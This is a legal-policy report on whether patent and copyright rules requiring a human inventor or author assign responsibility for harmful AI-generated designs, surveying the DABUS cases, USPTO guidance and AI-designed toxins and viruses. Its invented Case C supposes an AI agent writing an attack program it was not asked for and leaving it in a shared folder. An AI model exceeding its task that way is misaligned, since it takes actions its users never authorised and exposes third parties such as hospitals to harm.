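# Whether human inventorship and authorship rules assign responsibility for harmful designs made by AI

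## The question, the terms and three example cases

Most countries grant a patent only if the application names a natural person (a human being, not a company or a machine) as inventor. This rule is the human-inventor requirement. Most also grant copyright only for works that have a human author, which is the human-author requirement. Both rules date from a time when only people invented and wrote things. AI systems now propose molecules, genomes and computer programs that no person had thought of, and some of these designs could hurt people.

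Rules that require a human inventor or author seem to offer a way to find somebody responsible when an AI-made design causes harm, but few writers have checked whether they do. In *Responsibility for AI Inventions*, Acosta and Cuevas-Badallo (2025) note that scholars often debate responsibility for what AI systems do, but have paid less attention to responsibility for what they invent. They considered making the AI system a legal person that could bear responsibility, and concluded that this would raise problems arguably harder than the original one. That leaves humans and companies, and it is difficult to say which of them should be responsible.

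### Patents, copyrights and the people attached to them

A patent is a right that a state grants over an invention, which may be a product or a process. For a limited term, usually twenty years from filing, its holder can stop others from making, using or selling the invention. A patent does not give its holder permission to sell the invention, so the owner of a drug patent still needs a medicines regulator's approval to sell the drug. In exchange for the patent, the application must describe the invention well enough for a skilled reader to reproduce it, and the patent office normally publishes that description. Abbott (2023), a law professor and patent attorney who gave written evidence to a US Senate subcommittee, lists the system's purposes as encouraging innovation, disclosing confidential information and getting inventions to market, and does not include compensating people injured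 by inventions.

Copyright arises without an application when someone writes down or records an original work. It covers how the work expresses its ideas, not the ideas themselves. Computer code counts as a written work, so copyright is relevant to cyber designs, while a new molecule falls under patent law.

A patent's inventor, applicant and owner can be different people or companies. The inventor is whoever came up with the invention. The US test is conception, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. The US statute defines the inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter, as the law firm Fox Rothschild notes in its advice to applicants. The applicant files the application and argues for it. The owner holds the resulting right and is often the inventor's employer, because employment contracts commonly transfer inventions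 to the company. A chemist can therefore be the sole inventor of a product and have no say in whether anyone makes it.

The author of a work and the owner of its copyright can likewise be different parties. US law treats an employer as the author of what its staff write as part of their jobs, so the legal author is not always the person who did the writing. British law also provides for works that have no human author. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, as Abbott describes it, a computer-generated work belongs to the person who made the arrangements for its creation. This is an example of an imputation rule, which treats a chosen human or company as the inventor or author of what a machine produced.

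### Four meanings of "accountable"

People who say that someone should be accountable for a design made by an AI system may mean any of four things. An ordinary industrial accident shows how much the four differ. A tank at a chemical plant leaks and a neighbour falls ill.

Inspectors summon the plant manager, who has to explain what happened. This is answerability, which means being identifiable and obliged to give an account, even if the manager never pays anything.

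The neighbour sues, and the company pays damages under civil liability, a legal duty to compensate. If the claim is for negligence, the neighbour has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the illness. For some activities and products, the law imposes strict liability, which means the company has to pay however careful it was.

Criminal guilt is harder to establish. For serious offences, the prosecution generally has to prove both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, to a high standard. If the leak came from an honest mistake, perhaps no one committed a crime.

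Regulatory duty, unlike the rest, applies before anything goes wrong. The plant must have a permit, inspect its tanks and report certain incidents. A regulator can fine it for skipping an inspection even if no tank ever leaks.

"Liability" without an adjective covers any legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, including damages, criminal sentences and regulators' fines. "Accountability" loosely means answerability, liability or both. A human name on a public patent record is clearly of some use for answerability, because it gives an investigator someone to contact. It is much less obvious what the name contributes to compensation, conviction or a regulator's order.

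### Which designs have no human inventor

Abbott classifies inventions involving AI by who conceived the idea. In an AI-assisted invention, a person has the inventive idea and the AI system helps with "reduction to practice", the patent term for turning an idea into something that works. In an AI/human-generated invention, the system and a person each supply part of the idea. In an AI-generated invention, the system supplies the idea and nobody meets the usual test for being an inventor.

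Abbott considers the objection that someone involved in an AI-generated invention must be its inventor. The developer, meaning the organisation that builds and supplies the AI system, may not have known which problems the system would later work on, and we do not list an inventor's teachers or parents on a patent. The user, meaning the person who gives the system its task, may only have asked for a solution, and asking a colleague to solve a problem does not usually make someone an inventor. A user who picks one promising result out of many, or who sees a value in it that others would miss, has a better claim, but not if the system's output already shows what the result is good for.

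In the rest of this report, an autonomously generated design is one whose decisive idea came from an AI system and which no human conceived. The term follows Abbott's notion of an AI-generated invention but also covers computer code and designs that nobody tries to patent. "Autonomously" describes only where the idea came from, so people may still have set the system's goals and given it instructions.

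Abbott concedes that the extent to which AI automates invention "remains controversial". He is not neutral, because he was lead counsel in the DABUS litigation, a series of test cases that sought patents for an AI system's inventions. In guidance in the Federal Register (2025), the US Patent and Trademark Office says that one standard of inventorship applies to all inventions, whether or not the inventors used AI, and that only natural persons can meet it.

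In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) think that when a person and an AI agent work through a long task together, each responding to the other, it is often impossible in practice to tell who contributed which part. If they are right, a patent office could rarely distinguish AI-assisted from AI-generated inventions with confidence. Some cases would still be fairly clear, such as when a system returns a finished molecule in reply to a one-line request.

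### AI systems already originate hazardous designs

The standard example in chemistry is an experiment that Sean Ekins, Fabio Urbina and two co-authors published in 2022 in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. Ekins heads Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for medicines. A Swiss government laboratory had invited the company to speak at a security conference about how such tools could be misused, so the researchers set their molecule generator to look for toxic compounds instead of medicines. In under six hours it produced 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents. Many others were new, and the toxicity model predicted that some would be more poisonous than the publicly known agents.

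The point holds even if nobody made any of these molecules, though their lethal doses are only predictions. Two details matter more for responsibility than the headline number. The researchers chose toxicity as the goal but did not think up the new molecules, so a design can have an entirely human purpose and still lack a human inventor. They were also specialists with decades of experience, and they wrote of the potential for misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us". A court deciding what a careful developer should have foreseen would be interested in that remark, but would find the same claim much harder to accept from anyone after 2022.

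In later work, *Can Large Language Models Design Biological Weapons?* (Akogo, 2025) reports that an AI agent told to design toxic substances produced 1,020 proteins and 5,000 small molecules, which Akogo assessed only by computation. In *MolSafeEval*, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested 28 molecule-generating models on ordinary research tasks, such as designing a molecule to fit a particular protein, without asking for toxic molecules. For some models, the team's assessment system predicted that more than 90% of the output would be toxic to the respiratory system. The researchers think this is likely because the training data contain many molecules with the same toxicity.

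The figure needs careful handling, because Xu and colleagues measured toxicities that drug developers routinely screen for, which are a long way from chemical weapons, and the best version of their assessment system was right about 85% of the time on respiratory toxicity. Still, their finding is more troubling than the 2022 experiment for anyone who wants to assign blame, because the hazard was an unintended by-product, whereas people in the 2022 experiment wanted toxic molecules.

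In biology, a team at the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used a model it had trained on genetic sequences to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. According to Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025), the team built and tested 285 designs, and 16 of them worked. Each of the 16 had 67 to 392 mutations not found in its nearest natural relative, and the most distant might count as a new species by some definitions. *Science* published the peer-reviewed paper, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues, in August 2026.

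These viruses are not hazardous. In the team's tests they grew on only two strains of *E. coli*, both harmless laboratory strains, and the developers had left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. The work shows that an AI system can write a whole working viral genome, and about one in eighteen attempts succeeded. Whether the AI generated the genomes autonomously is doubtful, because the researchers chose a natural virus as the template, trained the model further on its relatives and filtered thousands of candidates before testing any. Under Abbott's criteria, the researchers might well qualify as inventors. Stephanie Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the precautions were largely voluntary. She quotes the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos, who co-wrote the paper on the 2022 chemistry experiment, as saying that rules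 for laboratories and pathogens already exist and that the difficulty is connecting them to a design stage that now takes place on a computer.

When an AI system writes a working attack program, the design is already the finished weapon, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it at no cost. In chemistry and biology, there is some reassurance in the fact that a predicted design still has to be made in a laboratory and may not work. Code needs no laboratory, and running the program is enough to show that it works.

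The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises overall biological and chemical risk. It also contains two facts that bear directly on responsibility. Most AI tools for biology are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so a developer may never learn who its users are. In 2025, several large developers added safeguards to new systems because they could not rule out that the systems would help novices develop weapons. This makes it hard for those developers to claim that they did not foresee the possibility.

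### The argument from the human name

The belief that inventorship and authorship rules supply someone to hold responsible comes down to a short argument.

1. The law requires a human inventor or author.
2. The person whom the applicant or claimant names is the real origin of the design.
3. The law makes the origin of a design answer for the harm it does.
4. So the requirement assigns a responsible party.

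The idea that inventorship and authorship rules also assign responsibility for harm is appealing. Mukherjee and Chang observe that authorship, inventorship and liability all rest on the assumption, often unstated, that a work or a harmful act can be traced back to a human being. If the law traces all three in the same way, the person recognized as a design's author or inventor should also be the person held liable for the harm it causes.

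But Mukherjee and Chang's own description of how tracing works with simple tools supports the opposite conclusion. They say inventorship goes to whoever conceived the invention, authorship to whoever gave creative direction, and liability to whoever made the operative decisions. In a one-person workshop the same person does all three, but in a drug company the chemist who conceives a compound, the manager who decides to skip a test and the firm that sells the product are different parties. This was true long before anyone used AI, so the name on a patent has only ever been a rough guide to whom to sue.

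AI adds a further difficulty because, by definition, nobody conceived an autonomously generated design. An applicant who applies the US test honestly has no one to name. If the form names a human anyway, either someone made a mistake or lied, or the law treats that person as the inventor under an imputation rule. So the claim that the named person is the real origin fails for the designs that prompted the question. Defenders of the argument could reply that a stand-in is better than nobody, or that the prospect of losing a patent gives companies a reason to keep people closely involved in research. Both replies have some merit, but they show only that the requirement makes it more likely that an informed human is available to question, not that this person must pay damages or has committed a crime.

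Someone who makes a harmful design may also never have to name its inventor or author. Patent law requires a name only from patent applicants, and someone building a weapon in secret does not want a patent. Copyright arises without registration, so a program can circulate for years before anyone has reason to say who wrote it.

Even if the argument fails, someone may still be responsible for the harm. Negligence, product liability, criminal law and safety regulation don't depend on who the inventor was, and any of them may apply to someone the patent form leaves out. Its failure therefore doesn't establish a responsibility gap, a situation in which harm occurs and no one meets the conditions for being held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, writing about machines that learn.

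### Three example cases

This report applies each body of law to the same three invented cases. Each case involves a developer, a deployer (the organisation that puts the AI system to use), a user and an injured third party.

**Case A, the patented compound.** A software company (the developer) licenses a molecule-generating system to a drug company (the deployer). A chemist at the drug company (the user) enters a disease target and asks for candidates. The system returns a ranked list, with an explanation of why the top compound should work, and the chemist forwards that compound unchanged. The drug company applies for a patent, names the chemist as inventor and becomes the patent owner. It then sends a sample to an outside laboratory without checking it for respiratory toxicity. A technician there inhales some and suffers permanent lung damage.

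**Case B, the escaped organism.** A research institute (the developer) publishes an open-weight biological design model, which anyone can download. An agricultural company hires a contractor to produce a microbe that protects crops. The contractor (the deployer) runs the model on its own computers, and one of its scientists (the user) specifies what the microbe should do. The model generates the design, and the contractor's staff build the microbe. It escapes because of a fault in the contractor's containment equipment, and a woman who lives nearby becomes seriously ill. Under the contract, the agricultural company will own any patent on the microbe, but nobody has applied for one yet, and both companies have kept the design confidential.

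**Case C, the borrowed attack program.** An AI company (the developer) supplies a general-purpose agent to a security firm (the deployer), whose clients pay it to find weaknesses in their networks. An analyst at the firm (the user) tells the agent to assess one client's defences and report back, but does not ask for an attack program. The agent writes one, uses it to confirm a weakness in the client's network and saves it in a shared folder with its other files. The analyst reads the report but never opens the program. Some months later, a criminal with no connection to the firm obtains a copy and uses it to attack a hospital, which loses its computer systems for four days. The hospital has to postpone a patient's treatment, and the patient suffers lasting harm. No one has sought a patent on the program or claimed copyright in it.

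## Why courts require a human inventor

Step 1 of the argument from the human name is a legal claim, and a series of test cases has settled most of it for patents. Courts had already held that companies and states cannot be inventors. They had to consider machines after Stephen Thaler, an American AI developer, began filing patent applications that named no human inventor in October 2018. The applications covered a food container with a fractal wall and a flashing light for attracting attention in an emergency. Thaler said that both came from DABUS (Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience), an AI system he had built. He and his collaborators, including Abbott, filed parallel applications around the world to establish that an AI system can invent and that its owner can hold the patent.

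The inventions in these cases, a food container and a light, were harmless, and nobody had been injured. The judges did not have to decide who would pay for an injury, so their silence about it proves little by itself. The reasons they gave for requiring a human inventor are better evidence of the requirement's purpose.

### No human inventor, no patent

On his US patent applications, Thaler listed DABUS as the sole inventor and, in the field for the inventor's last name, wrote that the invention was "generated by artificial intelligence". The patent office treated the applications as incomplete, and Thaler sued. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a three-judge panel of the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". The US Supreme Court had already held, in a case about a different statute, that "individual" means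 a human being unless Congress indicates otherwise, and the judges found no such indication in the Patent Act. The Act refers to an inventor as "himself" or "herself", never as "itself", and requires inventors to swear that they believe themselves to be the original inventor. Thaler had signed that statement on DABUS's behalf and had also filed a document assigning DABUS's rights to himself.

The court declined to consider what invention is or whether AI systems have rights, which it called "metaphysical matters". Thaler argued that patents on AI inventions would encourage innovation and disclosure, but the court dismissed this as speculative and without basis in the Act. The court left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help, which the US patent office now addresses in its guidance.

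British judges reached the same result by asking who is entitled to a patent. Section 7 of the Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as "the actual deviser of the invention". It allows a patent to go to the inventor, to someone with a better claim, such as an employer, or to a successor of either, "and to no other person". Section 13 requires applicants to identify whoever they believe to be the inventor and, if they are not the inventor, to indicate how they acquired the right to the patent. Thaler's attorney said that the invention was "entirely and solely conceived by DABUS" and that Thaler's right came from owning the machine.

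In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), all five justices of the UK Supreme Court rejected both answers. Lord Kitchin, who wrote the judgment, held that a deviser in the ordinary sense is a person and that anyone else who wants the patent must claim it through that person. If no person devised the invention, nobody else can acquire a right to the patent. The Act treats such an application as withdrawn, so Thaler's applications lapsed. Lord Kitchin stressed that the court was not deciding whether patents should be available for advances that machines make on their own, which he saw as a policy question about incentives and disclosure. He agreed with a judge in the court below that Parliament would have to amend the Act to allow such patents.

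The European Patent Office (EPO), which grants patents under the European Patent Convention, had decided its own DABUS case two years earlier. In *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021), its Legal Board of Appeal held that an inventor must be "a person with legal capacity", meaning someone who can hold legal rights and duties. The Board relied on the ordinary meaning of "inventor" and on the fact that the Convention gives the inventor the right to the patent. Thaler had first told the office that he acquired that right as DABUS's employer, and later that he was its successor in title. The office had rejected both explanations because a machine can neither be employed nor transfer a right.

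The Board was more sympathetic to Thaler's fallback request, which named no inventor. It agreed that the duty to name one arguably does not apply when no human invented anything, because the duty exists to give inventors certain rights. The request still failed because an applicant who is not the inventor must state where the right to the patent came from, and owning a machine does not make anyone the successor of an inventor. On this reasoning, the applicant's lack of a right to the patent is a bigger obstacle to a European patent on an autonomously generated design than the lack of a named inventor.

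Thaler initially won in Australia, where a single Federal Court judge held in July 2021 that an AI system could be an inventor, but the Full Federal Court overturned the ruling in April 2022. The Australian statute, like the British one, lets only the inventor or someone claiming through the inventor have the patent. IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023), a commentary comparing the two statutes, notes that the Australian one has no definition of an inventor like the British "actual deviser", which may be why the judge was willing to accept a machine.

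In Japan, Thaler entered "DABUS, an artificial intelligence that autonomously generated the invention" as the inventor's name. The Japan Patent Office told him to replace it with a natural person's name and dismissed the application when he did not. The Intellectual Property High Court upheld the dismissal in January 2025. *No AI Inventors* (Okumura, 2025) reports the court's reasoning that the Patent Act gives the right to a patent to a person who has made an invention, and has no provision for granting rights to anything without legal capacity. The court added that protecting AI inventions would require a broad assessment of the economic and industrial effects, and that this was a job for the legislature. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's final appeal on 4 March 2026, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese software-law centre.

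Thaler also told the Japanese court that requiring a human name for an AI invention would encourage applicants to name someone who was not the true inventor. As Okumura describes it, the court acknowledged that this might happen, but it kept the requirement and regarded the problem as one for legislation to fix. This counts against step 2 of the argument, which says that the named person is the real origin of the design.

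India's Patent Office recently held that an inventor must be a natural or legally recognised person who can hold and transfer rights, according to IP Helpdesk's *India's Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026). Owning an AI system, its source code or its hardware therefore does not make anyone an inventor. The office also found the food container obvious in light of what already existed, whereas the British courts had accepted for the purposes of the case that it was new and inventive.

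Authorities in China, South Korea and Canada have also taken the position that an AI system cannot be an inventor. China's patent office told applicants this in guidance issued in December 2024. The Seoul High Court upheld a refusal of Thaler's application in May 2024, and Canada's Commissioner of Patents refused another of his applications in June 2025.

USI's *Who can be an inventor?* notes that South Africa's patent office is the only one to have recognised DABUS as an inventor. The office does not examine inventorship claims in international applications, so it granted the patent without anyone in South Africa deciding whether a machine can invent. Because of this lack of examination, Kangxin's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* calls the significance of the grant "certainly overblown".

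### Does owning the machine give title to its inventions?

Thaler wanted the owner of DABUS, not the machine itself, to own whatever it produced. "Machines should not own patents", he told the EPO. He relied on accession, a doctrine of property law under which the owner of a thing also owns the new things it produces, as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. Thaler argued that he owned DABUS's inventions in the same way. He also argued that the inventions were expected, because he had designed the machine to invent, and that he was the first person to possess them.

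If this argument had succeeded, the owner of an AI system would have had a legal tie to every invention the system produced. A later court might then have asked whether someone who benefits from those inventions should also be liable for the harm they cause.

The English Court of Appeal rejected it by two votes to one in 2021. According to Slaughter and May's *Court of Appeal decides on whether DABUS is a patent inventor*, Lord Justice Arnold knew of no principle that people own the intangible rights their property creates. Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing reasoned that DABUS could not own an invention and so had nothing to transfer to Thaler. Lord Justice Birss, who dissented, agreed that a machine cannot be an inventor but would have let the applications proceed. He thought Thaler had met the requirements of section 13 by honestly stating what he believed had made the inventions and why he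 claimed the patents, and that it was not the patent office's job to decide whether his claim was sound.

The Supreme Court sided with the majority. Accession applies to tangible things, such as a calf, which is a new physical object that comes from an existing one. DABUS had supposedly produced concepts and descriptions of how to put them into practice, and the justices saw no principled basis for extending the doctrine to those. Thaler's argument also assumed that DABUS could be an inventor, which the court had just denied.

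Japan's Intellectual Property High Court rejected a similar claim under the Civil Code's rules on fruits. According to Yabe (2025), *AI as an Inventor of Patents?*, the court reasoned that DABUS was not a tangible thing that Thaler could possess and own.

These rulings concern who may claim an idea. They do not excuse the owner of an AI system from responsibility for what the system does. Similarly, a farmer may have to pay when a cow injures someone, under rules unrelated to who owns the cow's calf.

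### What the courts took on trust

None of the decisions against Thaler establishes that DABUS invented anything by itself. The British patent office could not investigate his factual claims, so it and the courts assumed that they were true. Lord Kitchin stressed that the question whether DABUS had in fact created the inventions "has therefore never been investigated". The US patent office also did not challenge Thaler's statement that he had not contributed to the conception. The British and American courts were therefore answering the hypothetical question of whether a machine could be an inventor if it had done this alone. According to IPwars, Australia's High Court approached the assumed facts differently.

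The assumption may have decided the British case. Lord Kitchin observed that Thaler had never claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as an advanced tool, and that the result "might well have been different" if he had. Two days after that judgment, Thaler named himself on a related application while still crediting DABUS. The resulting dispute reached the High Court in 2025 as *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*.

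The strict bar therefore blocks applicants who say that no human invented the design. Another applicant could give an AI system the same task, receive the same output and enter a human name, probably without objection. The bar gives companies a reason to describe their staff as inventors, whether or not they had the idea.

### Naming the person who set the machine to work

German judges have told applicants fairly precisely how to name an inventor when an AI produced the invention. In the case that led to the German Federal Court of Justice's *DABUS* decision (2024), Thaler submitted four versions of the inventor designation, and the court's answers depended closely on the wording.

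| What Thaler proposed | Did the court accept it? |
|---|---|
| DABUS as inventor, care of Thaler, with the note "The invention was created independently by artificial intelligence" | No. Only a natural person can be an inventor. |
| No inventor | No. An applicant must name one even when an AI system found the invention. |
| Thaler as inventor, with a sentence added to the description: "The present invention was created by an artificial intelligence called DABUS" | No. The sentence casts doubt on whether Thaler is the inventor. |
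| "Stephen L. Thaler, PhD, which prompted the artificial intelligence DABUS to generate the invention" | Yes. The wording presents DABUS as a means that Thaler used. |

The last two versions describe the same facts, one as an AI system creating the invention and the other as Thaler getting an AI system to create it. The court called the extra words in the accepted version legally irrelevant, because Thaler's name was clear without them.

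The judges used their existing test for joint inventors to explain how Thaler could be the inventor. Under German law, an inventor's contribution does not itself need to be inventive. The law excludes contributions that made no difference to the solution and those made on another person's instructions. For inventions found with AI, the court held that a human contribution is enough if it "has significantly influenced the overall success". It mentioned several candidates without choosing among them, including the system's manufacturer, owner or possessor, people who specially programmed or trained it, whoever started the search, and whoever checked and selected the results.

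The judges were confident that at least one such person would always exist, because they knew of no system that searches for technical solutions without any human preparation or influence. This standard is very easy to meet. Someone always builds the system and someone nearly always gives it a task, so there would be a person to name even if the AI were very capable. As the systems improve, however, that person's contribution may become very small.

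When an AI generates a design autonomously, this works like an imputation rule, because somebody who conceived nothing can become the inventor. The German court would not call it one, since it regards the named person as a genuine contributor.

A year later, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court reached a similar result in *B-2532/2024* (2025). The court refused an entry that read, in German, "DABUS, the invention was autonomously generated by an artificial intelligence", and it refused an application with no inventor, but it allowed Thaler to name himself. The Swiss patent office had objected that merely owning an AI system does not contribute to an invention. According to the court's press release, *Artificial Intelligence is not an inventor* (2025), a person qualifies as the inventor by contributing substantially to the AI system's processing of data, recognising the result as a patentable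 invention and applying for the patent. The parties could still appeal to the Federal Supreme Court.

The Swiss judges also looked at what Thaler had done, and at their request he submitted further evidence, including a statement on how DABUS had come to make the invention. Lenz & Staehelin's *AI cannot be an inventor* reports that the judges found he had trained DABUS, supplied data and received the output. After examining some evidence, they concluded that the food container had a human inventor, whereas the British judges decided their case on the assumption that it had none. Haug Partners' *Swiss Court Signals More Lenient Approach to AI Inventions* (2025) describes the Swiss threshold as relatively low and contrasts it with the significant human contribution that the US patent office requires.

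Thaler tried the same approach at the EPO with less success. He named himself on the official form and attached an addendum stating that DABUS had conceived the invention autonomously. The EPO refused the application in November 2024. CMS's *DABUS at the European Patent Office* explains that the form and the addendum contradicted each other, so the office had no clear statement of who the inventor was. On appeal, Thaler offered softer wording, similar to what the German court had accepted, which said he had "caused" DABUS to produce the invention. An EPO Board of Appeal dismissed the appeal in *T 0528/25 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2026). The official record lists rules on late requests among the relevant provisions, so the Board may never have ruled on the softer wording.

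The Board was nevertheless close to the German court on the principle. It reasoned that developing an invention with AI requires some human input, so an applicant can in principle identify "natural persons to whom a causal contribution to the invention is attributable" (quoted in Just Patent Law, 2026). The blog's post on the case, *T 0528/25* (2026), points out that the Board required a "legally capable person" and did not say "human". It speculates that the phrase could one day cover an AI system if a country's law let AI systems enter into legal transactions.

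The rulings would treat Case A differently. Under the US test, the chemist conceived nothing, having only entered a disease target and passed on the top result, so an honest application could not name an inventor. In Germany, starting the search might be enough to make the chemist the inventor, though the court left that open. The Swiss court relied partly on the fact that Thaler had trained DABUS, so under its reasoning the inventor might be an engineer who trained the molecule generator at the software company, which has no part in the patent application. These differences have no bearing on the technician's lung damage, and no court in the DABUS cases would have needed to know who sent out the unchecked sample.

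### What the requirement was for

Step 1 of the argument is correct for patents almost everywhere it has been tested. When courts went beyond the wording of their statutes to explain why an application must name an inventor, they cited ownership and the inventor's interests.

German judges speak of the "inventor's honour", a person's right to recognition for the invention. Before 1936, German patent law focused on the applicant, and the courts had developed a doctrine that some inventions belonged to a business. A statute that year gave the right to the patent to the human being whose creative work had produced the invention. The Swiss court traces the duty to name the inventor to a 1954 statute, which implemented an international treaty and met a demand that mattered particularly to employed inventors. The Swiss government had told parliament that naming inventors would protect their honour.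 In both countries, the requirement gave individuals a claim to credit when companies could easily take all of it.

In 2021, the EPO's Board said that naming the inventor protects the inventor's rights, helps with possible compensation claims under national law and identifies a legal basis for the applicant's title. The Board was discussing inventors' rights, so by "compensation" it seems to have meant payments that inventors themselves can claim, such as those some countries require employers to make, rather than compensation for injured people. The UK Supreme Court emphasised title, since a public record of who is said to be the inventor, and of how the applicant acquired the right, allows someone with a better claim to object.

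PhilTech Talks' *Inventorship and IP after Knowledge-Creating AI*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, traces the concept of the inventor from the economics of Venetian guilds, through the Romantic idea of genius, to corporate research, and considers what practical needs the concept met in each period. Its speaker thinks human contributions are becoming "increasingly nominal" even as courts insist on them.

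Responsibility for harm is not among the reasons in the American, British or German judgments or in the EPO's 2021 decision. Okumura, Yabe and IP Helpdesk do not report it as a reason in Japan or India either. Since nobody had been hurt, this omission alone is weak evidence that the rule was not meant to assign responsibility. Stronger evidence is that the rule excludes companies. US precedent bars them from being inventors, and the German court confirmed that the original right to an invention cannot arise in an organisation. Lawmakers who wanted to give injured people someone to sue would be unlikely to have excluded companies, which usually have more money than their employees and more control over what happens to an invention.

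The publication rules also suggest that the patent system isn't meant to make inventors answer to the public, because they let inventors keep their names out of view. In Britain, an inventor can have their name left out of the published patent if the patent office accepts their reasons. At the EPO, a written waiver is enough. Thaler had argued that the public has a right to know who made an invention, but the EPO's Board answered that the Convention contains no such right. An investigator could perhaps still get the name from the applicant.

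European patent law bars patents on inventions whose commercial use would offend public order or morality, which might include a chemical weapon. The Board mentioned this exclusion in 2021 to show how little an invention's origin matters. The exclusion depends on how people would use the invention, not on how it was made, so it would cover a dangerous design whether a chemist or a machine had conceived it.

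The penalty for breaking the human-inventor requirement also affects only patent rights. Thaler lost his applications and nothing else. If the drug company in Case A admitted that no human had conceived its compound, it could not patent the compound in the US, but it could still keep it and send out samples.

The requirement to name a human inventor could still help someone investigating an accident, although its drafters never considered that use. The German test would at least lead the investigator to a person who had influenced the result. The name's usefulness depends on its accuracy, which both the UK Supreme Court and the German Federal Court of Justice said patent offices do not normally check.

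## What a patent office checks when a person is named

Step 2 of the argument from the human name assumes that the person named on the patent form originated the design. US law has a fairly demanding test for who invented something with an AI system's help, but patent offices rarely check whether the named person would pass it.

### The US conception test

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has issued guidance on AI and inventorship twice in less than two years. The first version, from February 2024, borrowed the test courts use for joint inventors, which comes from a 1998 case, *Pannu v. Iolab*. Each person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work, and the contribution must be more than trivial compared with the whole invention and go beyond explaining what is already known.

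The office applied this test even to one person working alone with an AI system. *The Real Danger of AI Developers Becoming Unwanted Co-Inventors*, an article on the patent-law news site IPWatchdog, reports that someone who only gave the system a general problem, or recognised that its output was valuable, was not necessarily an inventor. It adds that building or training the system with a specific problem in mind could make a person one.

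The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) rescinded all of the 2024 guidance in November 2025. The office reasoned that an AI system is not a person and so cannot be a joint inventor, which means the *Pannu* test for joint inventorship does not apply when only one human is involved. The test still applies when two or more people share the work. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) also thinks the 2024 guidance misused *Pannu*.

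For a person working alone with AI, the ordinary conception test applies. It requires a definite and permanent idea of a particular solution, "not just a general goal or research plan". The person must understand every feature claimed in the patent well enough that someone with ordinary skill could make the invention work without extensive research. They must also be able to describe the invention in detail, because otherwise nobody could later prove that they had the whole idea. Fox Rothschild adds that the test applies separately to each of the patent's claims, the numbered statements that define what it covers.

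The USPTO now treats AI systems like laboratory equipment and research databases. They may "provide services and generate ideas", but they remain tools of the human who conceived the invention. This treatment assumes that a human conceived the invention, but no human conceives an autonomously generated design. The USPTO's guidance tells examiners to reject applications over inventorship only when they list an AI system or another non-human as an inventor.

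### Case A with a broad request and a detailed one

Under the conception test, the chemist in Case A is very probably not the inventor. The chemist entered a disease target, which is only a research goal, and did not know the compound's structure until the system displayed it.

A patent lawyer could still argue that the chemist is the inventor. After reading the output, the chemist has the complete structure in mind and can describe it exactly, and the USPTO quotes earlier cases in which inventors were free to use other people's ideas. But if a colleague had handed over the same compound, the colleague would be the inventor, however well the chemist understood it afterwards. Calling the system a tool rules it out as an inventor but doesn't show that the chemist conceived anything. The 2024 guidance covered people who merely recognise a good output, but the 2025 version does not mention them,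 which gives the lawyer a little more room to argue.

Now suppose the chemist has studied the target for months and worked out a molecule's core structure, the groups attached to it and why it should work. The chemist lists a few close variants and asks the system to estimate which would bind best to the target, and the company patents that one. The chemist would probably qualify as the inventor, because the chemist had a particular solution before the system ran and used the system much as a laboratory uses a measuring instrument.

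A long, detailed request can still state only a goal, as when a chemist lists twenty properties that a molecule should have. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) gives a similar example from engineering, in which a request for a mechanism that resists rotation during installation is still a research goal, even if the company can prove who typed it and when.

Some lawyers give prompts more weight. The law firm Nixon Peabody advises companies to keep prompts specific enough to show that the AI system was only following instructions, according to *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. In the firm's example, a company gives the system genetic data from particular cancer patients and tells it to find genes that meet set conditions. If the prompt only asked for every possible treatment in all the available cancer data, the company would need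 to show that a person then did creative selection or testing.

Selection is the hardest part to judge. According to IPWatchdog, engineers who can explain why the chosen candidate succeeds where the others fail have, in effect, described the invention, while those who can't have done much less. Companies tend to discard the rejected designs, along with the evidence of why anyone rejected them.

The software company's engineers are unlikely to be inventors in either version. They built a system that works on many targets, and IPWatchdog compares the makers of such general tools to people who write a reference work. The engineers might be inventors if they had built the system to solve the drug company's particular problem.

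If called as a witness after the technician's injury, the chemist who sketched the molecule could explain why it has its structure and what the alternatives were, while the chemist who typed in a disease target could only repeat what the system displayed.

### Little verification

The drug company would enter the same name on the same form in both versions. The USPTO would normally accept it, because the office presumes that the people named are the actual inventors unless someone proves otherwise. Shchetynin, Usta and Khan (2026), in *Inventorship in AI-Assisted Inventions*, report that the European Patent Office does not verify the name either, though it will object if the form lacks an address or a signature. They add that most countries do not require applicants to disclose how they made an invention.

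When Thaler's case reached the UK Supreme Court, Lord Kitchin asked whether the British patent office could have objected if Thaler had named himself as the inventor. Stuart Baran, the office's barrister, answered that it would have done nothing. He said the office does not ask "was it really him?" or whether a colleague was the true inventor, and does not check the electoral roll to see whether the named person exists.

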